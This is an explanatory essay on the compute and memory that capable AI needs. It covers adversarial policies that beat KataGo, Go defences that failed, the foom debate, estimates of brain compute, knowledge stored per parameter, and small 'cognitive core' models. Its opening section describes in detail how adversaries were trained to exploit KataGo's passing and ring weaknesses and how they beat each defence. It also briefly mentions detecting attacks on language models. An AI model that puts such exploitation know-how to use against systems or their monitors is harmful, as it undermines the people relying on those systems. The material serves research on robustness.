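The ratings of Go programs come from games against fairly ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues instead trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played many games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

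When KataGo played without search, one adversary won 99.9% of games by exploiting the rule that two consecutive passes end the game. The adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the Tromp-Taylor rules, then passed too. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The team then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. This adversary lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo does not defend the ring in time, and the adversary captures all of it with a single move. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at settings strong enough to easily beat the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute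 used to train KataGo.

Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent these results, because they put all players in a single order. By the Elo formula, a 97% score implies a lead of about 600 points, so a program that amateurs can beat would be rated about 600 points above one of the strongest Go players in the world.

The same kind of attack that beats KataGo also beats ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Human experts can carry it out without a computer's help.

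In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. The simplest defence was to train KataGo on ring positions. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of its training games from such positions, at first 0.08%. The resulting versions beat the original adversary, but training the adversary further produced new ones that won with larger rings. One won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times as many as it needs to be superhuman. Another used a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones and can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

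For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much compute as that version, won 81% of games against it when KataGo made short searches. The new adversary used another variation of the ring attack, which a human would find no harder to stop than the earlier ones.

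The ring attack still worked when the team replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, so they suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays itself rarely encounters positions it wouldn't create, so it can learn to judge the safety of stones in a way that fails badly on rings.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less computation to look for such gaps. It searches for situations in which a program does badly, without training an opponent.

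The claim that one graphics card is enough for superhuman Go is true for positions that arise in normal play, but less true for others. An attacker in Go has only a few hundred possible moves at a time, whereas someone trying to mislead a general assistant can type anything. A general system that has to be dependable may therefore need more training than its average scores suggest. It is less clear that running the system would take larger hardware, because a thousandfold increase in search didn't remove KataGo's weakness to such attacks, and large language models also fail on inputs designed to mislead them. An undependable system could also still cause harm if the harm requires only one success.

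### What AlphaGo Zero showed about general ability

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate about whether a single AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". The debate resumed in October 2017 after the release of AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky took as evidence for his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. His argument has roughly these steps.

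1. AlphaGo Zero is simple. It has one network, no hand-written features and no human games to learn from, yet three days of self-play made it superhuman.
2. On Hanson's view, ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge and from specialised parts that many companies supply.
3. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. One laboratory built it.
4. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. No AI had to improve itself for this to happen.
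5. General ability may therefore also need little complex machinery, and it could improve just as suddenly.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. But human players had the same complete rules and still needed centuries to learn the game well. If people now argued instead that the real world contains facts an AI can't absorb quickly, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

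Hanson didn't dispute that AlphaGo Zero was simple and impressive, but he objected to drawing conclusions about general ability from one game. Computer science has produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more, and had never suggested that all such tools had been found. In his experience, software solves most problems through complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than the overall design. He expected the same of any system with skills as broad as the world economy's. He thought people should look at broad systems, such as the human brain, to learn how complicated such systems must be.

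The main question is whether AlphaGo Zero was just another tool or part of a trend in which simple learning methods replace complicated combinations. A reader of Hanson's reply on LessWrong suggested two observations that would support Yudkowsky's view: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated.

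In 2023 another LessWrong user compared what Hanson and Yudkowsky had said between 2008 and 2013 with later events, and judged that Hanson had probably done slightly better. Yudkowsky had been right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and to expect AI before computer emulations of human brains. Hanson had correctly predicted that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread easily between them. He also did better on computing power, since Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, but progress after 2012 depended on enormous increases in compute.

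The reviewer found the evidence on human knowledge mixed. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II started from human games, and GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written. Other users disputed several of the reviewer's conclusions. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have made rapid progress if they had had today's research papers, even without today's chips.

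Events since 2023 have supported Yudkowsky's position on some points. Language models with broadly the same design have gone from writing passable essays to proving famous conjectures, which looks like greater capability without much greater complexity. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks far too long. But training still starts with human writing, and the best models are huge, which better fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content.

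### A simple method with a large product

Both men could be partly right, because "simple" can describe either a learning method or what it produces, and the two can differ enormously in size.

| | Learning method | Finished product | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Imitate the results of its own search | Tens of millions of parameters | 4.9 million games |
| GPT-3 | Predict the next token | 175 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
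| Human brain | Develops from a genome of about 775 megabytes | Perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | About 20 years |

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had almost the same design as GPT-2 from the year before. But it had 117 times as many parameters, so it needed 350 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3 for GPT-2.

Compute migration depends mostly on the finished system, which has to fit on a phone or a graphics card. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simple method can produce great skill, but weaker evidence that a system with broad skills will be small. Everything a Go network learns follows from about a page of rules. A drug's side effects or a particular court's customs don't follow from any short set of rules, so a system that uses them has to store them or look them up. The method can stay simple while the system grows with the number of such facts, unless a small reasoning core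 can rely on outside sources.

### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain does open-ended work, yet it weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, so such work doesn't inherently require a data centre. It is hard to estimate how large a computer would have to be to do the same work.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate the answer. He relied most on an estimate based on the brain's signals. The brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 signal a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, the computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith found this range plausible and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough.

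Other methods gave rough checks on the range. Scaling up from computer models of vision gave weak evidence that it wasn't much too low. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information suggests an upper limit, since at body temperature the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than 10^21 operations a second.

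One Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 simple operations a second, so a single chip would meet Carlsmith's central estimate. The top of the plausible range would take about a hundred, and a gaming card could handle the bottom. These estimates describe how much hardware would be enough with the right software, and a cleverly designed system might need much less, as chess programs do.

There are good reasons to doubt the figures. Scientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. If researchers can't yet reproduce 302 neurons, their assumptions about what matters in a brain with 10^11 neurons may be badly wrong. Carlsmith also warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates.

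Memory is a bigger problem for small hardware. Even at one bit per synapse, 10^14 synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, or the memory of more than 500 high-end gaming cards. One neuroscientist whom Carlsmith cites lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated them at every step. The brain also stores memory where it computes, while ordinary chips spend much of their time moving data. Carlsmith deliberately left memory and data movement out of his estimate, so it can't show which actual computers would be adequate. But many synapses may be redundant or serve purposes, such as controlling muscles, that an AI scientist could do without.

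The estimate also leaves out training. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in 20 years. That is only a tenth of the arithmetic needed to train a language model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. But a child starts with a brain that hundreds of millions of years of evolution made good at learning, and researchers may need a lot of compute to search for their own design.

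Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's work in a well-known forecast of when general AI would arrive. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, she averaged several guesses about how much compute general AI would take, then estimated when growing budgets and better algorithms would make that much available. Her central date was in the 2050s. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits the forecast with anticipating the importance of scale but judges this date no longer plausible. The error doesn't show that the brain estimates were too high, because the date also depended on how fast budgets would grow and algorithms would improve.

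### Byrnes's case for a compact core

The brain might also be evidence that a much better learning method exists. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", which language models lack and make up for with huge amounts of compute and research. He regards the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, as running more or less one uniform learning algorithm. The algorithm's design has to fit in the genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet it enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with survival on the savannah.

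If Byrnes is right, a broad system doesn't need a separately developed part for each kind of work. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. A future AI could do the same and would mainly need the ability to find things out.

Byrnes expects rapid change once someone discovers this algorithm. Language models quickly become useful by imitating human writing, but he thinks that imitation makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so it would have done most of the hard work by the time it seemed impressive. Byrnes guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research.

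Some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, took surprisingly long to appear. Byrnes uses this to answer the objection that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now if it existed, though he concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare. In 2025 he also used the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, though that didn't prove that the solution had to be complicated.

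The example now partly undercuts Byrnes's argument. The hypothesis did turn out to be provable, but the AI proof came from the kind of system he expected to remain a research aid, like a software library, and never become an autonomous researcher. His test for general AI was whether it could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. A proof doesn't meet that test, but it gives readers less reason to share his confidence that language models will stall. His warning doesn't depend entirely on that prediction, since he argues that the new algorithm would be just as dangerous if language models discovered it.

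A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that a simple core doesn't imply quick progress, because the core of modern language models can be explained in about 30 pages, yet they took many years of research to reach their present level. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replied that this long series of improvements came largely from language models' dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. That may be true, but nobody can check it before such a system exists.

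How much hardware a new method would need also depends on how different it is from current ones. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main steps towards today's models, from neural networks in the 1950s to the transformer in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and asks how far back a new approach would have to branch off. One that kept the transformer and changed only how it learns after training would probably still have a large number of parameters. Byrnes's prediction that little hardware will be needed requires a method that branches off much earlier.

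Even on Byrnes's assumptions, training might take more than one gaming card. He expects developers to compress the twenty years it takes to raise a human adult into a couple of weeks, which is about 500 times faster. If one card runs the system at human speed, and the system needs as much experience as a person, training it in two weeks would take about 500 cards. Those cards would cost about $800,000 at the RTX 4090's launch price of $1,599, which is too much for most households but affordable for a small company.

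## How much knowledge a model of a given size can hold

Most facts about the world, unlike what a Go network learns, don't follow from a short set of rules. A system that needs such facts and can't look them up has to store them in its parameters, so the number of facts it needs sets a minimum size for the system, however well it reasons.

### Facts that nobody can derive

The town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810. Almost everything else people know about the world would still be true if the town dated from 1811, so a model must either store the date or guess it.

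Picking one of *n* equally likely possibilities takes log2(*n*) bits of information. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, applies this to founding years. If an institution is known only to have begun between 1500 and 2025, there are 526 possible years, and specifying the right one takes about nine bits (log2(526) ≈ 9.04). Background knowledge can reduce this. If a town's name suggests that a railway company founded it, perhaps 60 years remain plausible, and the date takes only about six more bits, which reasoning cannot supply.

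A chess program can delete its endgame tables and still work out most of what it needs during the game, because the rules determine the consequences of every move. But a program can't recover a deleted list of founding years by computing for longer.

### How much a parameter can store

To measure a model's knowledge capacity, researchers need facts that it can't guess and whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained language models from scratch on short biographies of these people, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored.

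The information in such a collection is approximately

*N* log2(*N*₀/*N*) + *N* × *K* × log2(*D*)

Here *N* is the number of people, *N*₀ is the number of possible names, *K* is the number of attributes, and *D* is the number of equally likely values for each attribute. The first term covers which names occur, and the second covers everyone's attributes. With a million people, a billion possible names, and six attributes with 256 values each, the names take about 10 bits per person and the attributes take 48, so the whole collection takes about 58 million bits.

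Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their depth or width. A model with 29 million parameters could therefore hold the collection of biographies and use the facts in it to answer questions, which takes more than reciting the text.

The models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store two bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, they had stored only about one. In the largest experiment with 1,000 exposures, training on ten million biographies took eight and a half days on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. Creating a small model that holds this much knowledge therefore takes a lot of compute, even though the finished model may need little hardware to run.

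*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead of biographies. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits. A compression program can use a model's predictions to record a text in fewer bits. Recording the next token takes 11 bits if the model has learned nothing, but only one bit if training has raised the model's probability for the right token to one half. In that case, the model has memorised the other ten bits. The total memorised grew with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

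The two results measure different things, continuing a string and answering a question about a person. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a test like that of Morris and colleagues to random labels and a different family of tiny transformers, and found a much lower figure of about 0.78 bits per parameter. So there is no universal number of bits per parameter, although in all three experiments capacity grew roughly in proportion to parameter count.

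The table shows what the two larger figures imply for models of different sizes.

| Parameters | Memory at one byte each | Knowledge at 2 bits | Knowledge at 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB | 1.8 GB |
| 24 billion | 24 GB | 6 GB | 10.8 GB |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 250 GB | 450 GB |

A model with 4 billion parameters fits on a phone and could hold one gigabyte of knowledge. If a founding year takes nine bits, and linking it to the right name takes another 11, that is enough for 400 million founding years. The trillion-parameter model could hold 100 billion, but it would fill the memory of 42 high-end gaming cards.

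More precise parameters add little capacity. When Morris and colleagues doubled the memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each parameter to eight bits lost nothing, while rounding to four cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. By those figures, a 24-gigabyte card would hold about 6 gigabytes of knowledge with eight-bit parameters but only 4.2 gigabytes with four-bit ones, even though twice as many parameters would fit. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, and a better one might lose less.

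### What fits, and what gets in

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together. They put the combined text at 20.5 billion words and its knowledge at less than 14 billion bits, or about 0.7 bits per word. At three bits per token, storing the text word for word would take around 80 billion bits. Their estimate therefore depends on most of the text being repetition, phrasing and things a reader could infer. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

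Li cites a much higher estimate, by Lu and colleagues in 2024, that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. Wikidata has entries for millions of stars, genes and scientific papers, most of which no textbook mentions. The size a model needs therefore depends heavily on which facts it is expected to know.

Real models also use capacity to store text nobody needs them to remember. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven eighths of the training text was junk. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model had stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it would have without the junk. Putting a marker at the start of every useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, because the model learned which texts were worth remembering. After 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3 even without the marker.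 Better training could therefore put much more useful knowledge into a model without enlarging it.

Developers train even small models on far more text than they can hold. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At three bits per token, that text contains about 45 trillion bits, some 1,500 times the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. In their own experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that many passages share. Because everything a model learns has to fit within this limited capacity, it is less likely to retain an obscure fact than one that appears often in the training text.

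### Skills that need fewer parameters every year

Small models have nonetheless improved very quickly on benchmarks. To measure this, *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score, divided by the number the model has. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

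Xiao and colleagues estimated the reference sizes from two curves. They trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a curve relating a model's size to how well it predicts the correct answers to benchmark questions. They then used larger models to fit a second, S-shaped curve relating how well a model predicts those answers to its benchmark score. For any score, they could read both curves backwards to find the size of the reference model, trained on a trillion tokens, that would achieve it.

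Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The 2025 version of the study covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for these models. At that rate, density rises about elevenfold in a year, so a model with 7 billion parameters would match one with 75 billion from the year before.

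Four of the five benchmarks in the 2024 version test logic, mathematics or short programming tasks. The fifth, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions that require knowledge, but mostly knowledge found in many textbooks. Xiao and colleagues warn that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks, and that some developers may have trained their models on similar questions.

Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to more and better training data. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Rising density means that a model needs less hardware at inference to reach a given score, but developers may have achieved part of this reduction by using more training compute. Only one of the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues checked had a higher density than the model it came from, perhaps because developers hadn't trained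 the others for long enough.

### Obscure facts that don't shrink

Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, tested whether knowledge of obscure facts follows the same trend. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. About 900 come from Wikidata and records of computer scientists' publications. GPT-5 wrote most of the easier ones. To sort the questions, Li gave them to six "landmark" models of increasing size and assigned each question to the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong.

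| Tier | Landmark model's parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | 32 billion | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | 235 billion | The research field of Peter Druschel, a computer scientist |
| 5 | 1 trillion | The founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Undisclosed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | The research field of Jeffrey Helt, another computer scientist |
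| 7 | No landmark model answers correctly | The country that contains Tadekho Hill |

The Battle of Hastings is well known, so its place in the third tier suggests that one landmark's mistake can put a question in the wrong tier. The average over many questions is more informative than the result on any single question.

Li then compared scores with size for 93 open-weight models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from its score, the typical error was a factor of 1.5. The 90% error band is a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

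To look for a trend over time, Li fitted the equation

score = *a* + *b* × log10(parameters) + *c* × months

to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The value of *c* gives the monthly improvement among models of the same size. Without the time term, a tenfold increase in size was worth 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a doubling was worth about 0.045. If density doubled every 3.5 months, *c* would be +0.0129. The measured value was +0.0013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. Over the whole period, the Densing Law would predict a gain of about 42 percentage points at a fixed size, while the measured trend comes to about four.

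The result is compatible with some progress. If the central estimate is right, the density of obscure knowledge doubles about every three years. At the top of the confidence interval, it doubles about every 14 months, which would be a large gain over a decade but is still four times slower than the Densing Law.

Developers' published scores on other benchmarks fit the same pattern. This table gives Li's estimates of the monthly gain for models of the same size.

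| Benchmark | Main content | Points per month |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 0.82 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 1.99 |

The SimpleQA figure covers only ten models, so it adds limited support. Another test helps to show that reasoning cannot make up for a missing fact. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning and found that reasoning raised the average score by 2.3 points. It helped most on questions of medium difficulty, where it may have helped models recall facts they had stored, and made no difference in the hardest tier.

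### Weak points and replies

Two LessWrong users, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), wrote the most thorough reply, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They reran the analysis in the first version of Li's paper, which had estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. That version subtracted points for wrong answers, and its code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This helped small models, which guess more, and made scores rise too slowly with size, so any high score seemed to require an enormous model.

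Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. For one, about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. Fixing both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC regard this as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as a better estimate.

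Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that the method can't reliably estimate the size of closed models. The July 2026 version no longer penalises wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even that band is probably too narrow, because only two of the open model families used for calibration reach a trillion parameters.

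The flat time trend held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the open landmark models, and tried both scoring rules. The monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero, while the Densing Law's original doubling time would imply 0.0117. They object only to Li's claim to have refuted the law. The law concerns skills and common knowledge, while the flat trend concerns recall of obscure facts, so both trends can be real.

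Refusals may also hide some growth in knowledge. Newer models more often decline to answer when the answer is uncertain, and the July version scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its lower score may reflect more refusals rather than less knowledge. But the trend was also flat in the first version, which scored a refusal above a wrong answer, so refusals probably don't hide a large gain.

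A more serious doubt is whether developers have tried to improve this kind of knowledge. Companies compete on mathematics and programming, and few customers ask about obscure places like Tadekho Hill. One commenter on the LessWrong post expected developers to spend more of their training on synthetic data and automatically scored tasks than on rare facts. The trend was flat under those incentives, but Allen-Zhu and Li's results with marked texts suggest that developers could do better if they were determined to.

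The knowledge a model stores per parameter can't grow indefinitely, because an eight-bit parameter can't hold more than eight bits. A model that already stores two bits per parameter can therefore improve at most fourfold. Real models may have more room to improve, because useless information takes up some of their capacity. No such simple limit is known for skills, because nobody knows how short a description of good reasoning can be.

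### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network sends each token to only a few of them. A model might have a trillion parameters but use only 32 billion of them, its active parameters, for each token.

Among the 41 models of this type in Li's calibration, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for only 41%. This is probably because a model can use different experts for questions about a town and an enzyme. It needs only a few experts for each answer, but has to store them all to be able to answer both questions.

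Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, too narrow a range to explain much variation. In the first version of the paper, size estimates based on active parameters were only about 13% less accurate. Allen-Zhu and Li provide better evidence, because they controlled the facts and the training. Their model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at each step, but an ordinary model of the same total size could hold only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

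Using a model's knowledge therefore takes a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. The model has 32 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 6.4 × 10^10 operations. A gaming card that performs 10^14 useful operations a second could do the arithmetic for about 1,500 tokens a second, but it could hold only 24 of the model's 1,000 gigabytes. Stockfish's neural network has a similar imbalance but is small enough that this isn't a problem.

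The model could run from a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower than a graphics card's. A desktop computer reads perhaps 80 gigabytes a second from ordinary memory, so at one byte per parameter, reading the 32 billion parameters needed for each token takes about 0.4 seconds. That is too slow for most commercial services but might be acceptable to somebody with one important task and plenty of time. The computer would still need a terabyte of memory, far more than home computers have.

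Training compute depends on active parameters, so a regulatory limit on it would restrict this model about as much as an ordinary one with 32 billion parameters, even though this model can hold far more knowledge.

### How much of this knowledge matters

Hardly any job requires the facts in Li's upper tiers. Questions about individual computer scientists make up 43% of the hardest three tiers, and most of the others concern things like minor rivers, museums and sports clubs. The gains on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are more relevant to valuable work. Models of a fixed size have been improving on it by about 24 points a year, so the earlier ones evidently weren't limited by their number of parameters. Some of that gain may come from training on similar questions.

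Human experts also manage with little stored information. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated very roughly that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime. A model that stores two bits per parameter could hold that much in 500 million parameters. If it had to cover 1,000 occupations, and each required a billion bits that no other occupation used, it would need 500 billion parameters. Occupations share a lot of knowledge, so the real number should be lower, but the example suggests why a general assistant might need a large model when a specialist doesn't.

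A developer who wants a specialist model can also choose which facts it learns. In ordinary training, a model's chance of learning a fact depends on how often people have written it down. Li found that models learn a famous bridge's name much more easily than its opening year, because thousands of texts mention the bridge and few give the date. Someone training a model for one field can repeat that field's rare facts a thousand times and leave out unrelated ones. Storing ten million specialist facts at 50 bits each would take 250 million parameters.

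The need to store knowledge is therefore less of an obstacle to a narrow dangerous system than to a general one. A program that looks for flaws in software has to store facts about programming languages, common libraries and typical mistakes, but not about the code it is attacking, which it can read. Biology requires more specialised facts, though probably not more than a gaming card could hold. It also requires practical laboratory skills that nobody has written down, so even a larger model can't learn them from text.

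Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose in *Condensing Law of Security Information* that models of intermediate size are best at recognising attacks. They suggest that large models are so good at restoring damaged text that they internally correct the oddities that reveal an attack. If so, defenders might not need the largest models to monitor their systems. But the evidence for a best size comes from 12 models on one benchmark, and the formula behind it is an assumption. The paper is also about spotting suspicious inputs, so it has little bearing on how many facts a model can store or how large a model an attacker needs.

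Even the developer of a specialist model can't foresee every fact it will need, and models often give a wrong answer instead of declining when a fact is missing. Li found that 37 to 47% of answers to questions about founding years were wrong rather than refusals, compared with less than 1% for questions about capital cities. Any year looks plausible, so a model that lacks the right one can easily supply another. One invented detail could ruin the result of a task with many steps.

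## Whether knowledge can be kept outside the model

A computer can keep facts on a disk or fetch them from the internet, and give a model only the ones it needs for each task. If a small model can reason well with facts it has looked up, the limit of a few bits per parameter matters much less. The amount of fast memory a system needs would then depend on how well it has to reason rather than how much it has to know. This only works if a small model can reason well without storing most of the facts, and if looking facts up works nearly as well as having them stored in the model.

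### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy popularised the term "cognitive core" for such a model in June 2025. His post, which *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes, describes a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability. According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025), he imagined it always running by default on every personal computer.

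That October, he explained the idea to Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his account, training on internet text does two unrelated things, teaching the model facts and developing general ways to solve problems. Karpathy wants to keep the problem-solving and remove most of the facts. He suspects that the facts do harm, because models rely on them too much and cope badly with situations unlike anything on the internet. People, by contrast, are bad at memorising, which forces them to look for general patterns.

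Karpathy guessed that a very good core could have as few as a billion parameters. He thought that in 20 years such a model could hold a productive conversation, and would recognise when it lacked a fact and look it up. Patel was surprised that the figure was so large. He pointed out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, already did much better than the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion, and argued that the core might eventually shrink to tens of millions. Karpathy replied that anything interesting should take at least a billion parameters, though he conceded that the core might get a little smaller. Neither based his figure on a calculation. Karpathy's 20-year estimate already looks too cautious for some skills, since VibeThinker's 3 billion parameters were enough for competition maths in 2026.

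At one byte per parameter, a billion parameters take up one gigabyte and fit on almost any phone. They could also hold about twice as much knowledge as Landauer's rough estimate for a person. Karpathy wants the core to keep some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason about anything on its own.

Karpathy doesn't expect anyone to train such a core directly on the internet. A typical page in a training set is junk, such as a string of stock symbols, and he thinks today's models are large mainly because they memorise so much of it. Larger models would first have to turn this text into better training material, and the core would then probably learn from a larger model's outputs. He said in 2024 that models must "first get larger before they can get smaller", because examples of thinking are entangled with knowledge in the training text (quoted in Willison,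 2024). His proposal therefore supports the claim that capable systems will become cheap to run, but not the claim that a newcomer could create one cheaply without a large model to learn from.

### More reasoning from the same parameters

An ordinary transformer sends each token through its stack of layers once. A looped language model sends it through the same stack several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next, which adds computation without adding parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two such models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, to make up to four passes. After each pass, a small extra component estimates whether to stop, so easy tokens can take fewer passes. On most benchmarks, the two models matched ordinary ones with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

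Zhu and colleagues repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies to find out whether the looped models stored more knowledge or used it better. They trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on each biography 1,000 times. The models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops.

Running a model's layers repeatedly helped a lot when a task required combining pieces of knowledge. In one test, models had to work out long expressions in modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, and give the answer without writing any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, an ordinary two-layer model got 7.5% right, while a model that used its two layers six times got 78%. An ordinary model with twelve different layers, which does the same amount of computation, got 35%. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions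 that link several facts, such as who teaches a certain person's instructor.

This is the clearest evidence that reasoning can improve while storage stays the same. However, looping saves memory but doesn't reduce arithmetic. With four passes, the 2.6-billion-parameter model does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. That works well on a phone, where memory runs out first. But looping cuts the number of parameters only about threefold, while Karpathy's core would be a thousand times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

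### What larger models gain

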